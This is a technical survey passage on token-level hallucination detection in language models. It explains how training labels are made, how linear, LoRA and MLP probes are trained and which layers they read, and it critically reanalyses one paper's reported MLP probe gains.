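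The 56% is an illustration, because rates measured on planted errors may not hold for natural ones. Obeso and colleagues note that facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than the contents of a typical long answer. Planted errors can also look different from natural ones. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier that reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, where a language model had made up false answers on request, but only 66% to 69% on two sets of natural hallucinations. But Claude's recall on blatant fabrications could be higher than 80.6%, because a wholly invented article may be easier to notice than a single altered digit in a real date.

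As a further check, Obeso and colleagues had the larger Claude Opus 4 relabel 224 answers. The measured AUC of their probes rose by only about 0.01, so the choice between these two annotators hardly matters. But two models from the same developer may well make the same mistakes, which this comparison cannot reveal.

### Combining several critics

One remedy for a single annotator's mistakes is to use several. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, which introduces a system called TokenHD. They label errors in reasoning, mainly in solutions to maths problems. Four models act as critics: R1-Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Each reads a solution several times and copies out the parts it considers wrong. For token *i*, let aₖᵢ be the share of critic *k*'s readings that marked it. The label is a weighted average,

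sᵢ = w₁a₁ᵢ + w₂a₂ᵢ + w₃a₃ᵢ + w₄a₄ᵢ

with weights that add up to 1. Suppose the four shares are 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Equal weights give a label of 0.5, while weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 give 0.86. Because the label can be any value from 0 to 1, the detector can learn from doubtful cases as doubtful.

To choose the weights, Min and colleagues had two stronger and more expensive models, GPT-5 and o3, label a small validation set. They then picked the weights that minimised the squared difference between the critics' combined labels and these reference labels. The table gives the token-level F1 of the combined labels against the reference labels, on solutions with errors.

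| Critics | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 60.2 | 78.2 |
| QwQ-32B, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | 66.8 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | 70.0 | 78.8 |

When all critics had equal weight, adding each weaker critic made the labels worse. Learned weights fixed this, but the two weakest critics still didn't improve the labels, so a builder with a small budget could leave them out. Using o4-mini alone isn't enough, since detectors trained only on its labels did worse than those trained on the weighted labels.

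The critics often reformatted formulas when copying, and only 64% of their spans matched the original text. Obeso and colleagues discard such mismatched spans, but Min and colleagues had o4-mini correct them in up to three rounds, which raised the matching share to 98%. Min and colleagues also dropped any solution that had a wrong final answer but no marked error. This check is useful, but it requires knowing the right answer.

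Human raters, with help from Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the stronger models' reference labels 4.63 out of 5 for maths and science and 4.55 for code. These scores don't apply directly to the cheaper labels used for training.

The method suits maths because a critic can find an error by working through the solution. A critic cannot check a birthday or a case citation by reasoning alone. If all four critics have learned the same wrong date, their average will be wrong but look certain. For medical or legal facts, each critic would need web search or a database, as Claude had.

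### Human labels in RAGTruth

RAGTruth (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known dataset in which people marked the exact words that were wrong. Six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, each responded to 2,965 prompts that came with source material. The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, described restaurants and bars from structured data, and summarised news. Annotators marked 14,289 hallucinated spans in the 17,790 responses. For example, one response gives 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy as the time for the best 3D ultrasound pictures, but the source gives 24 to 30 weeks.

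The labels show whether the supplied document supports a statement, so a true statement counts as hallucinated if the document does not mention it. Niu and colleagues gave these true but unsupported spans an extra tag, so someone building a probe for facts about the world can remove them.

Training a token-level detector requires converting the marked spans into labels for single words or tokens. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, Itkin (2026) counts a word as hallucinated if more than half of its characters lie inside a marked span. By this rule, 5.6% of the tokens in RAGTruth are hallucinated, even though 43% of the responses contain at least one error.

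Two people labelled each response, and a third reviewed cases where they differed considerably. The first two agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans. Despite the review, many false spans seem to have been missed. Two independent annotators relabelled 408 of the responses for Blue Guardrails' *ragtruth-plus-plus*, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865, according to Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *RT4CHART*. The new annotators probably also applied a stricter standard, because missed spans alone are unlikely to explain a tenfold increase.

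Yu and colleagues relabelled a larger part of RAGTruth. They used a language model to check the responses, and its labels differed from the original ones in 58% of cases. Two of the researchers reviewed each of these cases. The relabelling raised the number of hallucination cases to 1.68 times the original count. When labels are this incomplete, a detector that correctly flags an unmarked error is scored as raising a false alarm.

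Language models tend to err in the other direction, by flagging too much. *LEMON* (2026) extends RAGTruth to three newer models with labels from Qwen2.5-32B. A check of these labels found that excessive flagging was the main problem and clear misses were rare. Claude's labels had a similar bias. A model could therefore propose spans, and a person could reject the wrong ones.

### Cheap labels for whole answers

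Weak supervision replaces careful annotation with quick, imperfect rules. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) had Llama 2 7B answer about 15,000 questions from SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages. A program accepts an answer if it contains the reference answer word for word. Otherwise, a small model converts the answer and the reference into lists of numbers, and the program accepts the answer if their similarity is at least 0.72. If the passage doesn't contain an answer to the question, the program looks for phrases such as "cannot determine". Mistral 7B also judges whether the passage supports the answer, and its judgment is the main training label.

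This needs no human labelling or web search, but an answer with the right date and an invented name would pass the first test. It also gives only one label per answer, so the training data doesn't show where an error is. *CORTEX* (2026) has a milder version of this problem because it uses HalluRAG, a dataset that labels only whole sentences. *CORTEX* marks every token of a false sentence as hallucinated, so in a 25-token sentence whose only error is a two-token year, 23 of the 25 positive labels would be wrong.

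Short trivia questions avoid the problem because only the answer needs a label. Obeso and colleagues added such questions to their training data. They sampled five answers to each and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the questions the model answers inconsistently, where Servedio and colleagues found probes weakest.

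### What to check before trusting a dataset

The share of "hallucinated" labels that are correct on natural text is the most useful figure, but publishers rarely give it. A buyer or builder can estimate it by checking a random sample of flagged spans. About 380 spans are enough to estimate a share near 56% to within five percentage points. Checking for errors that the annotator missed requires a separate sample of unmarked text.

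The mix of examples in a dataset also affects how well a detector scores. In RAGTruth, 69% of the descriptions of businesses contain a hallucination but only 29% of the answers to questions do, so a detector could score well partly by recognising the task, as *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) points out. Itkin reports that 53% of tokens in the English part of PsiloQA are hallucinated, nearly ten times the rate in RAGTruth, so a detector's precision on one dataset doesn't predict its precision on the other.

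The main gap for medicine and law is expertise in those fields. RAGTruth's annotators had degrees in English, communications or related fields, and Niu and colleagues kept to questions about daily life to make annotation easier. The legal prompts in LongFact++ cover only landmark cases, because models often refused to discuss less famous ones. Lawyers also need warnings about false claims on little-known judgments, but the dataset has few examples of these.

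Some errors are recognizable only to people trained in the field. When asked how to treat a woman with mania three days after she gave birth, Llama 3.3 70B suggested 600 to 900 mg of lithium a day, which Obeso and colleagues describe as too low for acute mania. Judging this answer requires a clinician who considers the whole case. An annotator checking names and numbers could easily pass it, because lithium is a real drug and people do take it at such doses.

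Having experts label tens of thousands of answers would be too expensive, so a hospital or law firm could train a probe on machine labels and pay specialists to label only a few hundred answers from its own work for testing. Chen and colleagues similarly treat human-verified labels as essential for test data and accept noisier ones for training. At least two specialists should label each test answer independently, because RAGTruth's annotators disagreed about one span in five even on everyday questions and restaurant descriptions.

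## Building and training a linear probe

Training a linear probe means finding the few thousand numbers that best separate tokens labelled as hallucinated from the rest. This takes little computation. Most of the effort goes into deciding which layer to read, which tokens to count and how heavily to weight them. Obeso and colleagues give a good default recipe, along with a stronger version that adjusts the language model as well as the probe but risks changing what the model writes.

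### The formula and how training sets its numbers

For token *i*, the probe computes

pᵢ = σ(**w** · **h**ᵢ + b)

As before, **w** holds the weights, *b* is a constant, and the sigmoid σ turns the total into a probability. The hidden state **h**ᵢ comes from one chosen layer and has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B.

The weights start at arbitrary values. A program computes the score pᵢ for each token in a labelled batch, measures how far the scores are from the labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap. The usual measure of the gap is binary cross-entropy (BCE), which is −ln pᵢ for a token labelled 1 (hallucinated) and −ln(1 − pᵢ) for a token labelled 0. A hallucinated token that scores 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one that scores 0.1 adds 2.30. Each token's effect on the weights is proportional to the difference between its score and its label.

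The language model does not change, so the builder can run it over each labelled answer once, save the hidden states and train many probes on them. For 8,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, the saved states from one layer take up about 65 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

A probe with thousands of weights can also fit chance patterns in its training data. The standard remedy is an L2 penalty, which adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss and so keeps each weight small unless the data strongly favour a large one. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured its effect on three models and three datasets of true and false answers written in advance. The penalty raised the average AUC from 0.928 to 0.952. A probe restricted to three directions did better than the full probe with 200 examples or fewer, but worse with 500 or more.

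Their results also help explain why a linear probe works. They subtracted the average hidden state of the factual answers from that of the hallucinated ones. Scoring answers along this direction gave an AUC of 0.834, and removing the direction from the hidden states reduced detection to chance. But on 817 answers that a model had written itself, the same direction gave an AUC of 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. A builder should therefore train on answers the target model generated, as Obeso and colleagues do, even though ready-made pairs of true and false statements are much easier to obtain.

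### Which layer to read

Obeso and colleagues read the layer 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Most other work finds that an earlier layer works best. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the last few layers discard information about confidence because predicting the next token does not require it.

The exact depth of the best layer varies a great deal. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, compared layers in three sizes of Qwen3 on trivia, maths and medical exam questions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared layers on financial questions, and *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared them in seven models of different sizes. The table shows some of the best layers.

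| Source | Model | Best layer, as share of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 44% |
| *Confidently Wrong* | Llama 3.1 8B | 50% |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 64% |
| *Detection Without Correction* | Qwen2.5-7B | 85% |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | Qwen3-8B | 69% |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | Qwen3-32B | 89% |

The two figures for Qwen2.5-7B differ by about 20 percentage points, so the best layer must depend on the data and on which token the probe reads, as well as on the model, and a builder can't just look it up.

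A poor choice of layer usually lowers AUC only slightly. Lee and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.918 at the last layer, 0.941 at the middle layer and 0.952 at the best one. Averaging the predictions of probes on the five best layers gave 0.954. In *Confidently Wrong*, AUC rose until about two thirds of the way through the model and then stayed between 0.76 and 0.79 up to the last layer, so reading at 95% of the model's depth loses almost nothing. These studies gave one score to each answer, though, and results may differ for single tokens in long text, so 95% is a reasonable starting point that a builder should check.

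The obvious way to choose a layer is to train a probe on every layer and compare the probes on held-out answers. This took Lee and colleagues about 30 seconds for 5,000 examples. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, offer a method that needs no labels. It estimates each layer's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the hidden states vary, by comparing each example's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The intrinsic dimension tends to peak in the middle layers and often again near the end. The method picks the first peak after which the dimension doesn't keep rising over the next few layers.

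The new method takes about 10 seconds, compared with 30 for training a probe on each layer and choosing by validation loss. On five sets of questions, the two methods had almost the same average AUC for Llama 3.1 8B (0.7253 and 0.7250), and the new one was slightly ahead for Mistral 7B (0.853 to 0.846). Its advantage was larger on summaries, at 0.771 to 0.712 for Mistral. Saving 20 seconds matters little when labelling the data takes days, so comparing probes from every layer is usually good enough for a detector of factual errors. The final test needs different answers from those used to choose the layer, because the winning layer's score on those answers is partly luck.

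### Which tokens carry the signal

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) cites a finding by Orgad and colleagues (2025) that probes detect errors best when they read the exact answer tokens. In its example, a question about the capital of South Carolina, the exact answer token is "Columbia". The question's tokens also contain some of the signal. With Qwen2.5-7B on trivia, Bhatnagar and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.87 from the question's tokens, before the model had written anything, and 0.94 with the answer's tokens.

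Researchers building a detector that gives one score per answer have to choose which token it reads. Finding the exact answer token normally requires the correct answer or help from another model, so many use the last token instead, which can be a bad choice. When Wang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, it answered no, then said that both were American and concluded that the answer was yes, so the last token came after the model had changed its answer. Reading the end of the first sentence instead improved every detection method they tried.

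A token-level probe avoids this choice when it runs, because it scores every token. The choice returns during training, since each label covers a whole entity span even if only one of its tokens shows the error. In "born in 2002", that token may be the final "02". *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) starts from a different hypothesis, that the first token of a false span carries the strongest signal. Both could be right, as an invented surname is wrong from its first syllable, while a wrong year may share its first two digits with the right one. Obeso and colleagues use a loss that works in either case.

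### The span-max loss

Suppose "born in 2002" is false and a probe gives its four tokens the scores below. All four have the label 1, so each token adds −ln p to the loss, where p is its score.

| Token | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| born | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| in | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| 02 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Total | | 6.32 |

These scores are close to ideal, because the probe gives the incorrect digits high scores and the harmless words low ones, yet the loss is large. About 96% of the gradient comes from the three tokens with low scores, and it trains the probe to flag words like "born" and "in". The same words also appear in true spans, where the label is 0, so the probe is trained on conflicting labels for them.

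The span-max loss uses only the highest score in the span. Here that score is 0.9, so the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. One high-scoring token is enough to make the loss low for a false span, but every token in a true span must score low. If the person really was born in 2002, the same four scores give a span-max loss of −ln(1 − 0.9), or about 2.30.

Training with span-max alone would start badly. An untrained probe's scores are arbitrary, so the highest one might fall on "born", and the loss would then reward the probe for flagging "born" and teach it nothing about "02". Obeso and colleagues therefore combine the two losses:

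L = (1 − ω) × Σᵢ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω × Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ in s)

The first sum runs over all tokens, with labels yᵢ and weights wᵢ, and the second over all labelled spans *s*. The share ω grows from 0 to 1 during training. Early on, every token contributes, so the probe learns roughly what false spans look like. Later, the span-max term focuses training on the most informative token in each span.

Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, analyse a related detector that gives one score to a whole answer, taking the maximum over the tokens for each of many learned features. They prove that if only *s* of an answer's *T* tokens carry any signal, averaging over the tokens instead of taking the maximum shrinks the training signal by a factor on the order of *T/s*. With one bad token in a 100-token answer, the factor could be 100. Most of Obeso and colleagues' spans have five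 tokens or fewer, so their probe has less to gain from taking the maximum.

Taking a maximum also makes false alarms more likely on long spans, because they have more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each token in a true span had an independent 2% chance of crossing the threshold, a five-token span would raise a false alarm 10% of the time and a 13-token span 23%. Neighbouring tokens' scores are not independent, so the real difference is probably smaller, but false alarms are still worth checking by span length, especially since citations, which matter most to lawyers, are among the longest entities.

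The formula has another weakness. Once ω reaches 1, tokens outside the labelled spans no longer affect the loss, so nothing in the last stage of training keeps their scores low. This doesn't matter in a test that scores only labelled spans, but in real use the spans aren't marked, and a high score on an ordinary word looks like a warning. A builder could stop ω at about 0.9 or find the entities separately. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) do the latter in *Features as Rewards*, using the LongFact++ prompts and a frozen Gemma 3 12B. One probe predicts whether each token continues an entity, and another then classifies the whole entity as hallucinated or not. The researchers found this division critical for reliable detection, although the second probe can't run until the entity is complete.

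### Weights for rare tokens

False tokens are rare. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens contains 200 entity tokens, of which 40 are false. A probe that scores every token near 0 classifies 96% of them correctly, and it learns mostly from easy words such as "the".

Obeso and colleagues give every token inside a labelled span a weight of 10, whether the span is true or false, and every other token a weight of 1. In the example, the 800 background tokens make up 29% of the total weight instead of 80%, so the probe learns mainly from comparing true entities with false ones. The low weight outside spans also limits the damage from errors that the annotator overlooked. Those tokens have the label 0, but flagging one adds only a tenth as much to the loss as flagging a token in a true span.

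Itkin's detector works from the text, without access to the model that wrote it. In training, Itkin gives extra weight only to hallucinated tokens. Each one's weight is the number of correct tokens per hallucinated token, about 17 when 5.6% of tokens are hallucinated. This gives the two groups equal total weight but distorts the scores. A token with a real 5.6% chance of being false would score 0.5, so users could not read the scores as probabilities. Weighting true and false entities equally avoids this particular distortion. *Neural Probe–Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) instead combines several objectives in one loss and uses a Bayesian search to find the best layer.

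### LoRA probes

A linear probe can use only information that is already linearly readable from the model's hidden states. A LoRA probe also changes the hidden states. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each of the model's large weight matrices *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, *BA*. For a *W* with 4,096 rows and columns, which has 16.8 million entries, an adapter of rank 16, a common size, has only 131,000. Obeso and colleagues put adapters in all the layers before the probe and train them together with **w** and *b*, so the model learns to produce hidden states in which false entities are easier to recognise.

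The model writes its answers from the same hidden states, however, so the adapters can change the text. To limit this, Obeso and colleagues add a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's probabilities for the next token are from the original's:

D = Σᵥ p_new(v) × ln(p_new(v) / p_old(v))

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and D is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the original model is split evenly between two tokens and the adapted one splits 55 to 45, D is about 0.005. A split of 72 to 28 gives about 0.10. The total loss is

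(1 − λ) × L + λ × D

where L is the probe's loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Probe | AUC | Divergence | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.8535 | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.8938 | 0.1048 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| LoRA, next-token penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.8938 | 0.0502 | 34.4% | 67.4% |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.50 | 0.8898 | 0.0046 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

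AUC measures detection on long factual answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answer to the original's, so 50% means no difference. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects.

Without a penalty, the LoRA probe detects more, but the model loses about 7.5 points on MMLU. A KL penalty of 0.50 keeps nine tenths of the gain in AUC and leaves the answers nearly unchanged. The 52.8% win rate is not evidence of an improvement, because the win rate was 46.3% at λ = 0.9999, where the penalty lets the adapters change almost nothing. The measure evidently has several points of noise.

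Obeso and colleagues used the setting in the third row for most of their experiments. It penalises the adapted model for predicting ordinary text badly, which is a less direct way to preserve its behaviour than the KL penalty. Their headline scores for LoRA probes therefore mostly come from adapters that would noticeably harm the model if it wrote with them. They measured those scores on text from the original model, so the scores still apply to a system that writes with the original and uses the adapted version only to check. With the KL penalty at 0.50, the two models write so similarly that it hardly matters which one produces the text.

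Obeso and colleagues noticed that models gave more cautious answers when the penalty was weak and the probe was on the last layer, a change that might be welcome. Asked about collagen for arthritis, the original Llama 3.1 8B listed studies with full journal details. The adapted version also cited studies, but then wrote in its reference list that it could not find them. For the woman with mania after childbirth, the adapted Llama 3.3 70B no longer gave a lithium dose, which is safer than a wrong dose but less useful to a doctor. The effect is too uncertain to rely on as a safety measure, because it was seen in a handful of selected examples and did not appear when the probe was on the usual layer.

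Mrykhin and Malykh leave the model's weights unchanged and train a few artificial token vectors, typically five, which they insert into the input alongside the question and answer. For Qwen3-8B, this raised AUC from 0.762 to 0.856 on trivia and from 0.700 to 0.734 on medical exam questions. Training on one GPU took about 85 minutes for the 8B model on trivia and about 27 hours for the 32B model on maths. Vectors at the start of the input change every later hidden state, so a builder who wants the original answers has to generate them without the vectors, then run the model again with the vectors to score them.

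### What each option costs and when to choose it

A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B needs about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, while the model needs roughly 16 billion. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that one prediction takes under half a millisecond. Detectors that need much more computation can also add little to generation time. NVIDIA's *UniProbe* runs several small neural networks over the internal states of a model that handles images and text, and it increases generation time by 6% while steering the output.

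LoRA adapters add almost no computation or memory if the builder merges them permanently into the model's weights, because the matrices keep their size. Using the adapted model only as a checker takes more computation, because every token must pass through a large model twice. The checker can share the original weights and switch the adapters on, so it needs little extra memory for weights. It can also read a finished answer in one pass, which is much faster than generating it, but the warnings then come only after the answer is complete.

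Labelling costs far more than training. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for Llama 3.1 8B in under two hours on one H100 GPU. Labelling with Claude cost about $0.70 per answer, or about $5,600 for the 8,000 long answers from that model and $15,400 for the 22,000 from all five models. The same labels work for both kinds of probe, so a builder who has paid for them can afford to train both and compare.

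The linear probe is the better starting point because it cannot change the model's answers and is easy to retrain or remove. A hospital that has already tested a model does not have to retest it after adding the probe. The KL-penalised LoRA probe makes sense if the linear probe misses too many errors and the builder can repeat the tests on the adapted model. Those tests should include the questions the model will be used to answer, since average scores such as MMLU can stay the same while the answer to a particular dosing question changes. If the answers must not change at all, the original model can write them and the adapted model can check them, which makes the KL penalty unnecessary.

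All of these options require access to the model's hidden states, which providers of closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra do not normally give customers. A law firm that uses a closed model would have to run its text through a second, open model and probe that instead. Running the second model then accounts for nearly all the cost.

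## Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network

An MLP probe passes the hidden state through one or more nonlinear layers to produce a score, so it can use combinations of the hidden state's values that a linear probe cannot. It still adds almost no computation to running the language model. The evidence that it detects more hallucinations is weak. One paper reports large gains, but its figures are inconsistent, and other researchers who trained both kinds of probe on the same hidden states found almost no difference. Scoring tokens together instead of one at a time helps more, although part of that gain depends on text the model has not generated yet.

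### What a line cannot separate

Suppose a hidden state holds two numbers. The first, *x*, is −1 if the text is about Marie Curie and 1 if it is about Louis Pasteur. The second, *y*, is −1 if the model has just given the birthplace as Warsaw and 1 if it has given it as Dole, the French town where Pasteur was born.

| Statement | (x, y) | True? | u₁ | u₂ | MLP's probability of hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
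| Curie, Warsaw | (−1, −1) | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Pasteur, Dole | (1, 1) | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Curie, Dole | (−1, 1) | No | 0 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Pasteur, Warsaw | (1, −1) | No | 2 | 0 | 0.95 |

A linear probe computes w₁x + w₂y + b, which would have to be positive for both false statements and negative for both true ones. But the values for the two false statements add up to 2b, and so do the values for the two true ones. Since 2b cannot be both positive and negative, no choice of weights works.

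An MLP can solve this with two intermediate numbers, u₁ = max(0, x − y) and u₂ = max(0, y − x). Replacing negative values with zero is a common nonlinear step called ReLU. One of the numbers is positive whenever the person and the place don't match, and σ(3u₁ + 3u₂ − 3) gives the probabilities in the table.

The false statements here link real things incorrectly, which is the kind of error that entity labels capture least well. An MLP has an advantage over a linear probe in detecting these errors only if the language model represents the person and the place but hasn't combined that information. The language model has nonlinear steps in every layer, and if one of them has already computed the mismatch, the result may lie along a single direction in later hidden states, where a linear probe can read it.

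Another risk is that a multilayer probe can compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model, which is partly why *Grounding Probes* uses a linear one. The MLP in the example has learned Curie's and Pasteur's birthplaces from its training data, so it would do well on a test about them but be useless on questions about anyone else.

### Liang and Wang's probe and its loss

Shize Liang and Hongzhi Wang argue for MLP probes in *Neural Probe–Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (December 2025). They trained a linear probe and an MLP probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the kind of labelled long answers that Obeso and colleagues produced. They say the language model is frozen, so training changes only the probe. The MLP takes one token's hidden state, shrinks it over several layers and outputs one probability. By default, it reads the layer 95% of the way through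 the model.

Its loss has four parts:

L = L_focal + λ₁ L_span + λ₂ L_sparse + λ₃ L_KL

Focal loss is a version of cross-entropy that gives less weight to easy tokens. Its usual form is −(1 − q)^γ ln q, where q is the probability the probe gives to the correct label and γ is often 2. With γ = 2, a token with q = 0.9 contributes 0.105 to ordinary cross-entropy but only 0.001 to the focal loss, while a token with q = 0.1 contributes 2.30 to cross-entropy and 1.87 to the focal loss. The hard token therefore counts about 1,800 times as much as the easy one, instead of 22 times. This suits long answers, where most tokens are easy background words.

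The span part scores each span by an average weighted heavily towards its highest-scoring tokens, which makes it a softer version of the span-max loss. The sparsity part discourages high scores on many tokens at once. The KL part penalises changes in the language model's predictions. To reduce noise, Liang and Wang also ignore the labels of any segment containing a token to which the model gave a very low probability, but this could remove some clear fabrications from the training data.

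They then removed each part in turn and measured how much performance dropped. R@0.1 is recall at the threshold where 10% of correct items are falsely flagged.

| Part removed | Change in AUC | Change in R@0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Focal | −0.372 | −0.441 |
| Sparsity | −0.057 | −0.139 |
| KL | −0.023 | −0.055 |
| Span | −0.013 | −0.171 |

The focal loss matters most because it carries most of the information from the labels, but that doesn't make it better than ordinary cross-entropy, the alternative a builder would consider. Itkin compared the two on a detector that reads text features, training it ten times with each loss. The AUC was 0.840 with focal loss and 0.839 with cross-entropy. Recall rose from 65% to 67%, and precision fell from 15.8% to 15.2%.

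The KL result is inconsistent with a frozen model, because the model's predictions cannot change, so the KL term would always be zero and removing it would have no effect. Obeso and colleagues omit this penalty when they train linear probes. Liang and Wang write that the term keeps a probe "with LoRA adapters" close to the original model, which suggests that they trained adapters in at least some runs. They also report a lower language-modelling loss with the MLP probe than with the linear one. This loss measures how well the model predicts text, and the choice of probe would not affect it in a frozen model. If adapters did change the model, they may account for some of the improvement that the paper attributes to the MLP.

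### The search for a layer

Liang and Wang choose the layer by Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding a good setting when each trial is expensive. It fits a curve with a margin of uncertainty to the results so far, then tries the layer with the largest expected improvement over the best one found. They begin with three random layers and run five more trials. In each trial they train a probe, measure its R@0.1 and give the layer a score:

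U = w × A − (1 − w) × M

Here A is detection performance and M is language-modelling loss, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and w sets the balance between them. The algorithm calculates M instead of measuring it, assuming that a probe disturbs the model more in layers where true and false text are easier to tell apart. The search therefore penalises layers for the separability that makes them useful, even though a probe cannot disturb a frozen model. Setting w to 1 would remove the problem.

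The paper includes a proof that the search approaches the best layer as the number of trials grows. But the algorithm picks the next layer by a different rule from the one in the proof, and eight trials are too few for a long-run guarantee to be much use.

Liang and Wang report that the best layers are 22 for Llama 3.1 8B and 29 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reports that the Qwen model has only 28 layers, and found the best ones between 19 and 25 on three sets of natural-language questions and claims. Software often counts the model's input as an extra hidden state, which would make number 29 the last layer, but Liang and Wang define their search as covering layer 1 to the last layer. These models have few enough layers that someone building a probe can try them all.

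### The reported gains

Liang and Wang tested both probes on four sets of labelled answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated the answers for LongFact and LongFact-Augmented. Llama 3.1 8B generated those for HealthBench (medical questions) and TriviaQA (short trivia questions).

| Test set | Probe | AUC | Accuracy | R@0.1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Linear | 0.9022 | 0.9022 | 0.6891 | 0.8829 | 0.5280 |
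| LongFact | MLP | 0.9528 | 0.9528 | 0.7024 | 0.8902 | 0.5715 |
| LongFact-Augmented | Linear | 0.8894 | 0.8894 | 0.6103 | 0.3043 | 0.5799 |
| LongFact-Augmented | MLP | 0.9404 | 0.9404 | 0.6395 | 0.4828 | 0.0784 |
| HealthBench | Linear | 0.9648 | 0.9648 | 0.7350 | 0.3962 | 0.3798 |
| HealthBench | MLP | 0.9549 | 0.9549 | 0.7695 | 0.3231 | 0.4904 |
| TriviaQA | Linear | 0.8336 | 0.8336 | 0.1730 | 0.1178 | 0.3255 |
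| TriviaQA | MLP | 0.9223 | 0.9223 | 0.6891 | 0.3886 | 0.4477 |

The MLP's reported scores are clearly higher than the linear probe's, with an AUC of 0.9528 against 0.9022 on LongFact and four times the R@0.1 on TriviaQA. But AUC and accuracy are identical in all eight rows, which cannot be right, because AUC depends only on how the probe ranks tokens, while accuracy also depends on the threshold and the base rate. In one of Aiersilan's tests, on simple statements about things like capitals and chemical symbols, a linear probe ranked the statements almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, but its accuracy was only 93% because 0.5 was the wrong threshold.

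The other columns help to show which of the two measures the repeated number is. If a share π of tokens is false, a probe with recall R and precision P misses a share π(1 − R) of all tokens and raises false alarms on πR(1/P − 1). These two add up to 1 − A, where A is accuracy, so

π = (1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P)

Both probes should have faced the same tokens, so both rows for a test set should give the same base rate.

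| Test set | Base rate from the linear row | Base rate from the MLP row |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 18.0% | 9.5% |
| LongFact-Augmented | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| HealthBench | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| TriviaQA | 5.3% | 6.2% |

The HealthBench rates agree to within a hundredth of a percentage point, which would be very unlikely if the repeated number were an AUC. That number is probably accuracy, in which case the paper's main table contains no AUC for either probe. The two LongFact rates differ by a factor of almost two, so at least one number in those rows is probably wrong.

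Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 97% of the time on HealthBench, more often than either probe. The linear probe has the higher repeated number on HealthBench, the only medical test, whatever that number measures.

On LongFact-Augmented, the MLP flags 7.8% of the false tokens, while the linear probe flags 58%. The MLP's R@0.1 is slightly higher than the linear probe's, so it ranks tokens well enough, but its threshold is much too high. A hospital that adopted the MLP with that threshold would miss more than nine in ten false tokens. Liang and Wang also overstate the rise in precision on TriviaQA. They report an increase of more than 270%, but going from 0.1178 to 0.3886 is an increase of 230%.

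R@0.1 is the best remaining basis for comparison. The MLP leads by 1.3 points on LongFact, 2.9 on LongFact-Augmented, 3.5 on HealthBench and 52 on TriviaQA. Its TriviaQA score, 0.6891, is identical to the linear probe's score on LongFact, so it may be a copying error. Without that result, the only evidence for the MLP is a gain of 1.3 to 3.5 points on the other three datasets, reported without error bars.

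### Token scores and entity scores

Obeso and colleagues report AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90 on LongFact for LoRA probes on Qwen2.5-7B and two other models. These figures cannot be compared with the 0.95 that Liang and Wang report for an MLP probe, which leaves the language model unchanged. Even if 0.95 were a genuine AUC, it would measure performance on tokens, whereas Obeso and colleagues score entities.

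Suppose an answer has 40 false entity tokens, 160 true entity tokens and 800 background tokens such as "the" and "was". A probe ranks a false token above a true entity token 85% of the time and above a background token 98% of the time. Across all the correct tokens, its AUC is

(160 × 0.85 + 800 × 0.98) / 960 ≈ 0.96

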